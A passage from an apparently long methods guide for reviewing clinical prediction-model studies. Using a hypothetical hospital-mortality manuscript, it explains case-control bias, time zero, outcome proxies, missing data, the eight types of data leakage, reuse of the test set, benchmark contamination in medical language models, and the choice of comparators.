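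Nobody knows how common such data sets are. Barnett plans to audit 100 of them. Other papers have studied something their data didn't contain. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, reports that three papers used her public data set to test methods of detecting deception from brain recordings, although it contains no brain recordings. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), more than a dozen papers seem to have used fingerprint images that came without blood types.

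A good description of where the data came from can be short. *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Complications*, a study of stroke patients, names the Stroke Registry of Northwestern Germany, which has collected data on adults prospectively since 2000 and covered 155 hospitals at the time. The paper also links to the form that staff used to collect the data. A reviewer can check all of this. The invented manuscript names one hospital as its source, but the authors should add the dates and explain who extracted the records and how.

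### Who was included

A study of real patients can still include the wrong ones. Researchers often recruit people who clearly have a disease (cases) and healthy people who clearly do not (controls), because this is quick and yields plenty of cases even when the disease is rare. Such a case-control sample can make a model look better than it is, because the two groups are unusually easy to tell apart and the outcome is far more common than it would be in practice.

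The table shows the results of applying a hypothetical model to two samples of 1,000 people each. The model flags 80% of people with the outcome (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people without it (its specificity).

| | Half have the outcome | 4% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 32 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 96 |
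| Positive results that are right | 400 of 450 (89%) | 32 of 128 (25%) |

The model is equally good at its task in both columns. In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence π (the share of people with the outcome), the chance that a positive result is right is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

The right-hand column has the same numbers of deaths and survivors as the invented manuscript's test set. If the manuscript's network had this sensitivity and specificity, three out of four alarms would be false.

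Predicted risks are wrong for the same reason. A model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls starts from a baseline risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. In a hospital where 4% of patients die, the baseline odds are 1 to 24, so the model's odds are 24 times too high. A predicted risk of 80% is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 24 gives odds of 1 to 6, a risk of about 14%. Researchers can make this correction if they know the true prevalence and drew both groups at random from the same population.

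With such random draws, changing the ratio of cases to controls does not affect the AUROC, which only compares pairs of one case and one control. Choosing patients who are easy to classify does affect it, and no formula can correct this afterwards. For example, suppose half of the people without the outcome are well and half are ill with something else. The model correctly classifies 99% of the well and 81% of the ill as negative, giving the overall specificity of 90% in the table. A study that recruits only healthy controls would report 99%, although a doctor would mostly want the model to distinguish patients with the outcome from people ill with something else.

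The invented manuscript does not have this problem, because deaths make up 4% of its admissions and its survivors were hospital patients too. A reviewer should still ask whether the 5,000 admissions were all those in some period. If the researchers kept only patients who stayed at least two days or had a full set of blood tests, the network's performance applies to those patients and not necessarily to everyone admitted.

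Data from a well-known source can also cover an unusually narrow group. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites an estimate that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 trained their models on the same data set. That data set has 768 records, all from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s.

### When the prediction is made

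Time zero is the moment at which a doctor would use the model. Staff have to be able to recognise that moment when it comes, the predictors have to be available by then, and the outcome has to come later. For the invented manuscript time zero is hospital admission. If the network needs blood results from the first day, however, its real time zero is the end of that day, and patients who died or went home earlier do not belong in the study. (Using a predictor recorded after time zero is a form of data leakage.)

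Many studies described as prediction have no time zero. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies that applied machine learning to chronic kidney disease. They counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an identifiable starting point, predictors known by then, and a kidney outcome a meaningful interval after that point. Only 46 qualified. Another 122 classified disease that was already present, which can be useful for diagnosis but gives no early warning. None of the studies that used public benchmark data predicted a future outcome.

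A subtler mistake is to choose time zero by looking back from the outcome. To predict heart attacks six months ahead, researchers might take records from six months before each patient's heart attack and compare them with records from healthy people. The model may separate the two groups well, but a doctor cannot know which patients are six months away from a heart attack. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this distortion temporal bias. It differs from selection bias in that it concerns when researchers observe people, not which people are in the study.

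One study demonstrated the difference between a look-back and a forward-looking design using childbirth, because the course of pregnancy is well known. It drew on American insurance claims for 2015 and matched 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December by age and postcode to 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. In the look-back design, the models used one month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. In the forward-looking design, they used every woman's records from January.

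Models trained and tested on look-back records performed best. The same models performed far worse when tested on January records, and models both trained and tested on January records fell in between. The drop was largely due to missed births. Most women who gave birth between October and December were not yet pregnant in January, or only just, so their records held little information. The look-back models had learned to recognise women who were about six months pregnant, so they confidently classed the women who gave birth in those later months as not going to give birth.

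Both designs used the same groups of women, half of whom gave birth, so the difference cannot be due to easy controls or a changed prevalence. Yuan and colleagues chose childbirth as an extreme case. The effect should be smaller for a disease that develops slowly, and it should disappear for predictors that never change, such as genes.

The same bias can exaggerate the importance of a single predictor. The INTERHEART study measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people who had just had a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues simulated what the study would have found if it had measured these people at random earlier times. The association with heart attacks shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size if levels had risen gradually, but hardly changed if they had jumped early and stayed high. No one had measured the earlier levels, so the simulation cannot show which estimate is right.

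The length of the look-back can affect whether a study finds an effect. A Spanish study used heart attack patients' reports of their olive oil consumption over the past year and found a protective effect, but an Italian study covering two years did not. Yuan and colleagues ran simulated studies of both kinds on records from nearly 100,000 American nurses. The simulated studies detected the effect with a one-year look-back, but only 41% found a statistically significant effect with a two-year look-back.

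The simplest remedy is to make the prediction at an event that staff can recognise when it happens, such as a birthday, the first of January or a hospital admission. Researchers who need a case-control design can instead vary the look-back at random, provided that it reaches back far enough, or take several periods from each person's history. The invented manuscript is sound on this point if its predictors date from admission. But if the researchers used each patient's last blood tests before death or discharge, the network may mainly have learned to recognise dying patients.

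### What counts as the outcome

Researchers often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they use a substitute from the records. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of health-care costs standing in for a patient's needs and a documented diagnosis standing in for disease. Patients with poor access to care may have low costs however ill they are, and patients who are never tested get no diagnosis.

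Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts have a disease, but doctors test 90% of people in the first district and 50% in the second. If the test makes no errors, the records will show the disease in 9% of people in the first district and 5% in the second. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will predict a lower risk for people in the second district, although their actual risk is the same. The problem will not show up in its AUROC, because the data used to evaluate the model are missing diagnoses in the same way.

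Billing codes raise similar difficulties because their purpose is payment. Adebamowo and colleagues add that the same code can mean different things in different hospitals or years. A paper can at least show how it derived outcomes from codes. *Development and validation of prediction models for stroke and myocardial infarction*, a study of insurance claims from people with type 2 diabetes, gives its rules for identifying patients and both outcomes. It also uses the four quarters of 2014 as a run-in period to separate people who already had a diabetes diagnosis from those with a new one.

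When a person judges the outcome, reviewers need to know what other information that person had seen. For example, a model might predict pneumonia partly from a blood marker of inflammation. If the doctors who decide which patients have pneumonia know the marker's value, they will probably lean towards the diagnosis when it is high. The model's measured accuracy then includes its success at predicting the doctors' reasoning. This matters a lot for diagnoses that depend on judgement, but little for death from any cause, the outcome in the invented manuscript.

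Public data sets rarely come with this information. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* used public X-ray images. Their documentation states that a consultant surgeon verified the fracture labels, but it does not describe the process in enough detail to assess it.

### Missing values and unfinished follow-up

Nearly every set of patient records has gaps, which is why the almost complete Kaggle tables looked suspicious. The gaps are seldom random. Doctors order a lactate test, for instance, mainly when a patient looks seriously ill. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 admissions in the invented manuscript have no lactate result, and that only 10 of these ended in death. Leaving out those 1,000 admissions would raise the death rate from 4% to 4.75% and exclude patients whom the network would have to assess in practice.

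Researchers can instead estimate the missing values from the other predictors. Multiple imputation does this several times and combines the results, so that the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. It assumes that the recorded information explains why values are missing, which nobody can fully check. Researchers can also let the model use the absence of a test as a predictor. This can work well, but the predictions may get worse if the hospital changes its rules on testing.

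Outcomes can be missing too. A patient is censored if follow-up stops before the outcome occurs or the prediction period ends. Suppose 100 patients enter a study of 30-day deaths. When the researchers close the data set, 20 have died, 50 have survived 30 days, and 30 are alive but have been followed for less than 30 days. Leaving out the last 30 gives a risk of 20 in 70, or 29%. Counting them as survivors gives 20%. The true figure could be anything from 20% to 50%. Survival analysis handles this better by counting each patient for as long as their follow-up lasted, on the assumption that censored patients have the same later risk as similar patients who are still being followed.

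The problem was acute early in the covid-19 pandemic, when researchers worked with patients who had only just fallen ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review that then covered 51 studies, found the length of follow-up unclear in most of them. Two studies reported median follow-up, 8.4 days in one and 15 days in the other.

The most likely gap in the invented manuscript's data is deaths after discharge. If the researchers used only the hospital's own records, a patient who went home on day 5 and died there on day 20 would count as a survivor. Linking the records to a death register would fix this, and a reviewer should ask whether the researchers did so.

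### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Authors often follow a prediction result with a chart of the most important predictors. One common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the predictors according to how much each one moved it. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for patients similar to the patient in question. Suleiman and colleagues caution that neither method alone establishes that an explanation is stable, clinically meaningful or useful for decisions.

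Even a stable explanation would describe only how the model predicts death, and a factor can help predict death without causing it. In the invented manuscript, for example, oxygen treatment might come top of the chart because doctors give oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, and those patients die more often. Withholding oxygen would kill some of them. Few readers would suggest doing so, but if the chart showed a less familiar drug or a vitamin level instead, advice to change it could sound reasonable.

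Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look low-risk. Suppose the hospital watches patients with a certain heart condition so closely that they die less often than others with similar test results. The network will learn to associate the condition with low risk. This prediction is correct under current care, but if doctors use it to decide who can do without close monitoring, they will take away the care that kept the risk low. A study should therefore state whether its predictions assume that patients' current treatments will continue.

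These charts are also unstable when predictors overlap. Two blood tests of kidney function carry much of the same information, so a network can use either one. Retraining it from different random weights may swap the tests' places in the chart without changing the network's accuracy.

If the rest of the study is sound, the invented manuscript supports the claim that its model can identify patients at high risk of dying within 30 days. Advice on treatment would require a randomised trial, or an observational study designed to compare similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment.

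### Taking the data set as given

In a benchmark, someone else has already chosen the patients, the timing, the outcome and how to handle missing values. Competitors therefore do not need to ask the questions an epidemiologist would ask first, and many could not answer them. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a history of shared biomedical data, reports that Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025. It adds that in one recent biomedical challenge, many of the most active forum participants knew little about the medical topic but helped to find many potential solutions.

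Working this way is reasonable if the claim is about methods. Kaggle's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data sets on the site are meant for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". Some authors respect this limit. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its authors cannot confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and uses the data only as a benchmark. But most of the papers that Gibson and colleagues found recommended their models for practice.

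A badly designed data set can mislead even researchers who only want to compare methods. In the childbirth experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared a neural network with logistic regression. The network did better when they tested both models on look-back records, but worse when they tested the same models on the January records, which are closer to what a clinic would have.

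## Data leakage between training and testing

Data leakage occurs when model development uses information that would not be available in a fair test or in real use. It usually makes the measured performance too high, and it can produce a false result even in a study with real patients and a clear time zero.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers whose authors had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage, and together they covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The true number must be higher, because most of the 22 checked only the papers' text, not their code. Nobody drew these papers as a sample, so a reviewer cannot use the count to estimate how likely the next manuscript is to have a leak.

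### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types in three groups. The table shows how each could occur in the invented manuscript.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty separation | No test set | The researchers report the AUROC for the admissions they trained on |
| Faulty separation | Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing blood results using all 5,000 admissions, then split |
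| Faulty separation | Joint selection of predictors | They keep the 20 predictors most strongly related to death in all 5,000 admissions |
| Faulty separation | Duplicates | An export error copies some admissions, and the copies land on both sides |
| Giveaway predictors | Illegitimate predictors | They use diagnosis codes that staff assign after discharge |
| Unrepresentative test data | Temporal leakage | They train on later admissions and test on earlier ones |
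| Unrepresentative test data | Dependence between training and test cases | One patient's two admissions land on different sides |
| Unrepresentative test data | Sampling bias | They leave out patients who are hard to classify |

Some of these errors look like careful preparation. When a dataset contains few deaths, researchers often copy them, or generate similar artificial ones, so that the network trains on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. In the invented manuscript, each of the 200 deaths would have to appear 24 times to match the 4,800 survivors. If the researchers made the copies before splitting the data, practically every death in the test set would also be in the training set, and the network could score well by memorising them.

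Kapoor and Narayanan also list sampling bias, a less obvious form of leakage that earlier work did not include. Their example is a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Epidemiologists call this selection bias, and it raises a model's score in the same way as recruiting only healthy controls.

### One patient on both sides

The 1,000 patients admitted twice account for 2,000 of the invented manuscript's 5,000 admissions, so a test set made up of a random fifth of admissions includes about 400 of theirs. For each of the 400, the patient's other admission had an 80% chance of going into the training set, so about 400 × 0.8 = 320 test admissions come from patients who also appear in the training data. The other 80 or so come from about 40 patients with both admissions in the test set.

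A patient's age, chronic diseases and usual blood values change little between two admissions, and a flexible network can memorise the combination together with the outcome. If a patient is admitted on 1 March, goes home, is readmitted on 10 March and dies on 20 March, the death falls within 30 days of both admissions. A network that has memorised one admission in training can correctly predict the outcome of the other in testing without having learned anything about why patients die.

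This can affect the AUROC a lot. If the 320 admissions are spread evenly among deaths and survivors, 68% of each group are new to the network, and only 0.68 × 0.68 = 46% of the pairs compare two new patients. A hypothetical AUROC of 0.85 in those pairs and 0.96 in the rest would average to the reported 0.91, and nothing in the manuscript rules these values out.

The remedy is to split the data by patient. The researchers randomly assign 3,200 patients to training and 800 to testing, and keep all of a patient's admissions in the same set. The test set still has about 1,000 admissions and 40 deaths, and none of its patients are in the training set. About 200 of the test patients have two admissions, which the researchers have to allow for when they calculate a confidence interval.

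One defence of the overlap is that a real hospital also sees returning patients, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this kind of overlap if the claim is about data with the same overlap. A random split by admission would still be wrong, because for about half of the 320 the training set contains the patient's later admission, which would not have happened at the time of prediction. A hospital that wants a model only for its own future patients should train on earlier admissions and test on later ones.

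### Slices of the same brain

A well-known example of this problem comes from brain imaging. An MRI scan is a stack of images called slices, and many networks classify one slice at a time. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) used scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people. When they split the slices randomly between training and testing, one of their networks classified 94% of the test slices correctly. When they kept all of a person's slices in the same set, the same kind of network classified 66% correctly.

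They then gave each person a random diagnosis, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. Splitting by slice still gave about 95% accuracy, while splitting by person gave about 50%, no better than guessing. The networks must have been recognising people and recalling their labels. With only 34 people, splitting by slice gave 99% and splitting by person between 54% and 57%. Yagis and colleagues caution that their networks overfitted badly, so a better-trained one might have scored above 66% on new people, narrowing the gap between the two methods.

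Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and found that mean accuracy rose with the risk of leakage, consistent with this experiment. It was 78.5% in the 27 low-risk studies, 91.3% in the 11 moderate-risk studies and 97.1% in the six high-risk studies. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, which changed only the split, because these studies also differed in their patients and methods. Most of the moderate-risk studies described their methods too vaguely to judge the risk, and a vague description alongside very high accuracy is a reason to question the result.

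The review reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period included only three studies, two of them high-risk. Reporting is still poor. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans, and that few such studies reported whether they had split their data by person.

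### Predictors that give away the outcome

Splitting the data by patient does not prevent leakage from a predictor that reveals the outcome. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticised a study that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. The model was tested on unseen data from the following year, which is good practice. But as Kapoor and Narayanan explain, the predictors included drugs for high blood pressure, which make the prediction trivial for patients already taking them.

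Billing codes cause the same problem in hospital data. Coders usually assign them after discharge and do not record when doctors made each diagnosis, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the codes reveal, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions and 8,417 deaths in hospital. They split the admissions by date and removed from the later sets any patients who were also in the training set.

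Models that used only the codes, with no blood tests or vital signs, predicted death in hospital with AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976. The most useful codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on the code for superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because staff record something so minor only when a patient is fairly stable.

Suppose the authors of the invented manuscript split by patient and still get 0.91, but then add discharge codes. Say that 30 of the 40 patients who died have a code for cardiac arrest, brain death or palliative care, and that 10 of the 960 survivors have one too. If the network puts everyone with such a code at the top, it gets 30 × 950 = 28,500 pairs right and 10 × 10 = 100 pairs wrong. In the remaining 9,800 pairs the codes do not separate the two patients. If the network still ranks 91% of those correctly, the new AUROC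 is

$$\frac{28{,}500+0.91\times 9{,}800}{38{,}400}\approx 0.97$$

The manuscript looks much stronger, but none of these codes exist when a patient arrives. A doctor using the network at admission would get none of the improvement, and the network might do worse than before because it has learned to depend on the missing information.

Leakage from an admission's codes is common. Ramadan and colleagues examined 100 well-cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as predictors, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The researchers did not rerun the 37 models, so it is unknown how much the leakage inflated each model's measured performance. They also could not examine studies based on private data.

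Flagging codes for conditions that were already present on admission, as some hospitals do, does not prevent leakage, because staff add the flags after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the record system stored each piece of information. They also want papers to state when each class of predictor becomes available. Codes from earlier admissions can be acceptable if they were final by the time of prediction.

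The length of a record can also reveal the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which records end at onset for patients who develop sepsis and at discharge for everyone else. A model can then learn that patients coming off a ventilator do not get sepsis, because only the longer records include that stage.

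In the most extreme cases, the predictors define the outcome. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines public autism screening data in which the label comes from the questionnaire score, so a model given the questionnaire answers only has to learn the scoring rule.

### When the complex model loses its lead

Leakage could be fairly harmless in a comparison of methods if it raised every model's score by the same amount. Kapoor and Narayanan tested whether it does in studies that predict civil war from data such as a country's GDP and poverty rate. Political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models predicted civil war far better than logistic regression.

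Their search found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four to claim that a complex model had beaten logistic regression. All four appeared in leading journals. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two wrongly reused a data set with values already filled in, and the fourth used predictors that were proxies for the outcome.

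Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three papers the complex models no longer did better than logistic regression, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had affected the simple models too, but complex models can fit a false pattern more closely and so gain more from it. Four papers on one topic do not rule out a real advantage for complex models, but they do show that reviewers should distrust a new method's lead over simpler ones as much as its score. Kapoor and Narayanan could redo the analyses only because the original researchers had shared their code.

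### How much each leak costs

Since 2024, researchers have measured the effects of different leaks on the same data. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced leaks in four data sets when predicting age, reasoning ability and attention problems from connections between brain regions. The table gives the results for one data set, with 424 to 605 participants. The first row is the correlation between predicted and actual values without a leak, and the other rows show how much each leak changed it.

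| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Selecting predictors on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Repeating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting up families | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusting for covariates on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Selecting predictors on all the data inflated measured performance the most. Among 10,000 predictors unrelated to the outcome, about 500 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. If researchers select those 500 using data that include the test participants, the chance associations will also hold in the test set. The inflation was greatest for attention problems, which the model could not predict at all without leakage, and smallest for age, which had a strong real association with the predictors.

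Other leaks hardly mattered. Correcting for scanner differences using all the data changed the correlation by at most 0.01. Splitting families between the training and test sets had more effect in a sample made up entirely of twins, but still changed the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.04. Adjusting for covariates using the combined training and test data made the models look worse than they were.

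These are typical results, and a single small study can differ a lot from them. When Rosenblatt and colleagues took samples of 100 people from the largest data set, splitting families between the training and test data changed the correlation for reasoning by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, started from an autism pipeline with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.999 and removed its five leaks. Two of its three data sources were self-scoring questionnaires, and removing them lowered balanced accuracy by 0.362. It fell by another 0.080 when they replaced probabilities that the code had generated from the true labels and stopped using the test site to choose the model. Fitting the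 scanner correction without the test site lowered it by 0.013. The best system they could report without these leaks had a balanced accuracy of 0.632, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The effects of leakage can be hard to predict. Fitting the scanner correction on all sites helped some of the models but harmed the pipeline's graph neural network by distorting the connection strengths it uses as input. Refitting the correction without the test site raised that network's AUROC from 0.578 to 0.648. Reviewers should therefore be careful about claiming that a particular leak explains a particular result. They should be most suspicious of people who appear in both the training and test data, predictors chosen using the test outcomes, and predictors that contain the outcome.

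### Using the test set more than once

Researchers can keep training and test patients separate and still leak information by using the test set repeatedly to choose a model. Suppose that, in the invented manuscript, researchers try 20 settings and report the best test score, although all 20 networks have a true AUROC of 0.85. With 40 deaths in the test set, chance typically moves a measured AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would average about 0.92. The gain would be smaller in practice because all the networks are tested on the same patients, but the reported score would still be too high.

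Early stopping can easily leak test data into training without researchers noticing. A network trains in rounds, and researchers often stop when its score on held-out data no longer improves. If those data are the test set, they are choosing among dozens of versions of the network by test score. The autism pipeline used data from the test site to choose which version to keep. When Ubaida and colleagues no longer used the test site's data for this choice, the network predicted the same class for almost everyone.

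Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in competitions an independent organiser keeps the test data, whereas most scientists have the whole data set from the start. Readers therefore have to trust that the scientists looked at the test data only once.

### A paper that audited its own code

In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of model on MIMIC-IV to identify patients with sepsis in 27 groups defined by other illnesses. They then checked the paper against its code and published what they found.

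The data-extraction script put no upper time limit on the predictors, so measurements taken after the sepsis admission may have entered the records of patients with sepsis. The scripts for the three neural networks filled in missing values with medians from the whole data set before splitting it. Two of the three used the test portion for early stopping as well as for the final score, and none used cross-validation. The original manuscript had also described predictor-selection and class-weighting methods that were not in these scripts, and Wu and colleagues removed both descriptions.

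These faults probably differ in importance. Medians barely change when a fifth of the patients are added, and calculating them does not use the outcome. More elaborate methods can use the outcome to fill in a missing predictor, which is much more dangerous. The missing time limit could matter a great deal, because sepsis and its treatment change many blood results. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect of any fault, but they withdrew the claim of early prediction and now call the task retrospective classification.

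They could not find the scripts for the other five kinds of model, which included the best performers, so nobody can check the paper's strongest results. A reviewer who had seen only the original manuscript could not have known that parts of its methods section did not match the code.

### Test questions in the training text

Large language models learn from text, much of it from the internet. Many studies test them on medical exam questions that are also on the internet. If a question and its answer were in the training text, a model may answer correctly from memory. This overlap, called contamination, is hard to rule out because outsiders usually cannot search the training text.

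*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025) estimates contamination for a test built from public questions. The contamination ratio was 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models were notably less accurate on a subset of 200 uncontaminated questions, but their reasoning scores hardly changed. Medical experts had written new reference explanations for the reasoning part of the test, which suggests that new material protects well against contamination.

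Another check is to give a model the first half of a question and see whether it completes it word for word. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (2026) used this check and found a clear divide between commercial and open models, with little sign of memorised text in OpenAI's models. A close match is strong evidence that the question was in the model's training data, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model may have learned the answer without being able to reproduce the question.

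Developers can also look for overlap before they train. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* (2026) compared 30,058 possible training items with ten public medical test sets and removed 4,015 (13.4%), nearly all because they shared a run of 13 words with a test question. Only 188 were exact copies, so a search for identical questions would have missed most of the overlap. However, the study fine-tuned an existing model, so this screening could not remove overlap from that model's earlier training data.

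Indirect arguments also cannot establish whether models memorised the test questions. *OpenMedEval* (2026) compared 172 open models and found that those built for reasoning scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher than general ones of similar or larger size. Memorisation alone would not easily explain this gap, because any of the models could have memorised the questions. But *OpenMedEval* acknowledges that memorisation could have raised all the scores while reasoning determined the order. A reviewer can reasonably ask for results on questions written after the model's training ended.

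### What the text shows and what needs the code

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that researchers complete a 21-question information sheet arguing that their study has none of the eight types of leakage. The sheet gives reviewers specific statements to challenge, but nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Reviews of published studies have the same limit. One used papers' written descriptions to rate the leakage risk as low in 93.4% of 91 neuroimaging papers.

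The table lists what a reviewer can look for. The last column gives the number of the matching question in the evaluation half of PROBAST+AI.

| Possible leak | What the text can show | What needs code or data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test set | Which data the reported score comes from | Whether the score really comes from those data | 4.1 |
| Patients or copies on both sides | Numbers of patients and records, and which of the two the authors split | Whether any patient's identifier is in both sets | 4.5 |
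| Preparation or selection before the split | The order of the steps | Whether the scripts follow that order | 4.5, or 4.6 for resampling |
| Repeated use of the test set | Whether there was a separate tuning set | Which data decided when training stopped | 4.5 |
| Giveaway predictors | The full list, with the time each becomes available | Whether the extraction script enforces a time limit | 2.4 |
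| Unrepresentative test data | Dates, places and exclusions | Whether the scripts exclude anyone else | 1.3 |

Even the code may not reveal repeated use of a test set, because researchers rarely keep the scripts of models they abandoned.

Moons and colleagues define data leakage more narrowly than Kapoor and Narayanan do, as development data getting into the evaluation. An assessor who looks for leakage only under question 4.5 could therefore pass a model that uses discharge codes. Discharge codes belong under question 2.4, which covers whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used. Question 4.5 also requires the researchers to show that they avoided leakage.

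The text of the invented manuscript is enough to answer "no" to 4.5. The reviewer should ask the authors to split the data by patient, retrain the network and report the new AUROC. As a quick first check, they could recalculate the AUROC for the roughly 680 test admissions whose patients are not in the training set. That group would include only about 27 deaths and hardly any returning patients, so a small drop would mean little, but a fall from 0.91 to 0.75 would be hard to explain without leakage.

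## What the model is compared with

Suppose the network in the invented manuscript is retrained on data split by patient and still gets an AUROC of 0.91. A reader would still not know what the network adds. If ranking the same patients by a few vital signs scored 0.90, the gain would be 0.01, or about 384 of the 38,400 pairs. If the best alternative scored 0.75, the gain would be large. A study therefore needs a comparator, and the choice of comparator determines which question the study can answer.

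| Comparator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A well-fitted regression with the same predictors | Does the more complex method predict better? |
| The risk score already in use | Would predictions improve if the hospital replaced the score? |
| Clinicians | Does the model judge as well as the people who do the task now? |
| Clinicians assisted by the model | Do clinicians judge better with the model than without it? |
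| The best published score on a shared data set | Is the method better than earlier methods on those data? |

Researchers have to test the model and whichever comparator they choose on the same patients. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (Yimer, Belsti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 models for women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. The AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.92, but follow-up ranged from 2 to 30 years and the number of candidate predictors from 5 to more than 1,100. Because of these differences, the reviewers declined to pool the results and criticised an earlier review for doing so. For the same reason, a model with an AUROC of 0.91 in one hospital is not necessarily better than a model with an AUROC of 0.85 in another.

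### A simpler model

Logistic regression is the usual simple comparator. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had used both regression and machine learning on clinical data. They found 282 comparisons of AUROC and checked each for five signs of unfairness:

- unclear or biased testing
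- selecting predictors from the data for only one of the models
- handling continuous predictors differently
- giving the models different predictors
- correcting for class imbalance in only one model

On the logit scale, ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), the average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18) in the 145 comparisons with none of the five signs. In the other 137, machine learning averaged 0.34 higher, enough to raise an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85. The first interval still includes modest real differences, since a shift of 0.18 would move an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.83.

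The review is now mostly of historical interest. Half of the studies it covered had 1,250 participants or fewer, and 22 of the 26 that used neural networks used networks with a single hidden layer. The review also excluded images and other data with very large numbers of variables.

### Tabular records in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of tabular records, where each patient is a row and each predictor a column, have often found that more complex methods predict little or no better than logistic regression. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, logistic regression and three methods based on decision trees had almost identical discrimination and calibration. The paper suggests that the risk of high blood pressure is related to age and body mass index in a fairly simple way, so a more flexible model can add little. In *Machine learning models for predicting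 metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, regression had slightly higher discrimination than the other methods. In *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of detecting depression in patients with lung disease, none of the more complex methods was meaningfully better than regression.

Reviews that compare models across studies are weaker evidence because the patients differ as well as the models. A 2025 stroke review, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, reports a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). A 2025 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, found that complex models did very well on their training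 data but worse than regression on validation data, with a C-index (a ranking measure similar to the AUROC) of 0.76 against 0.80.

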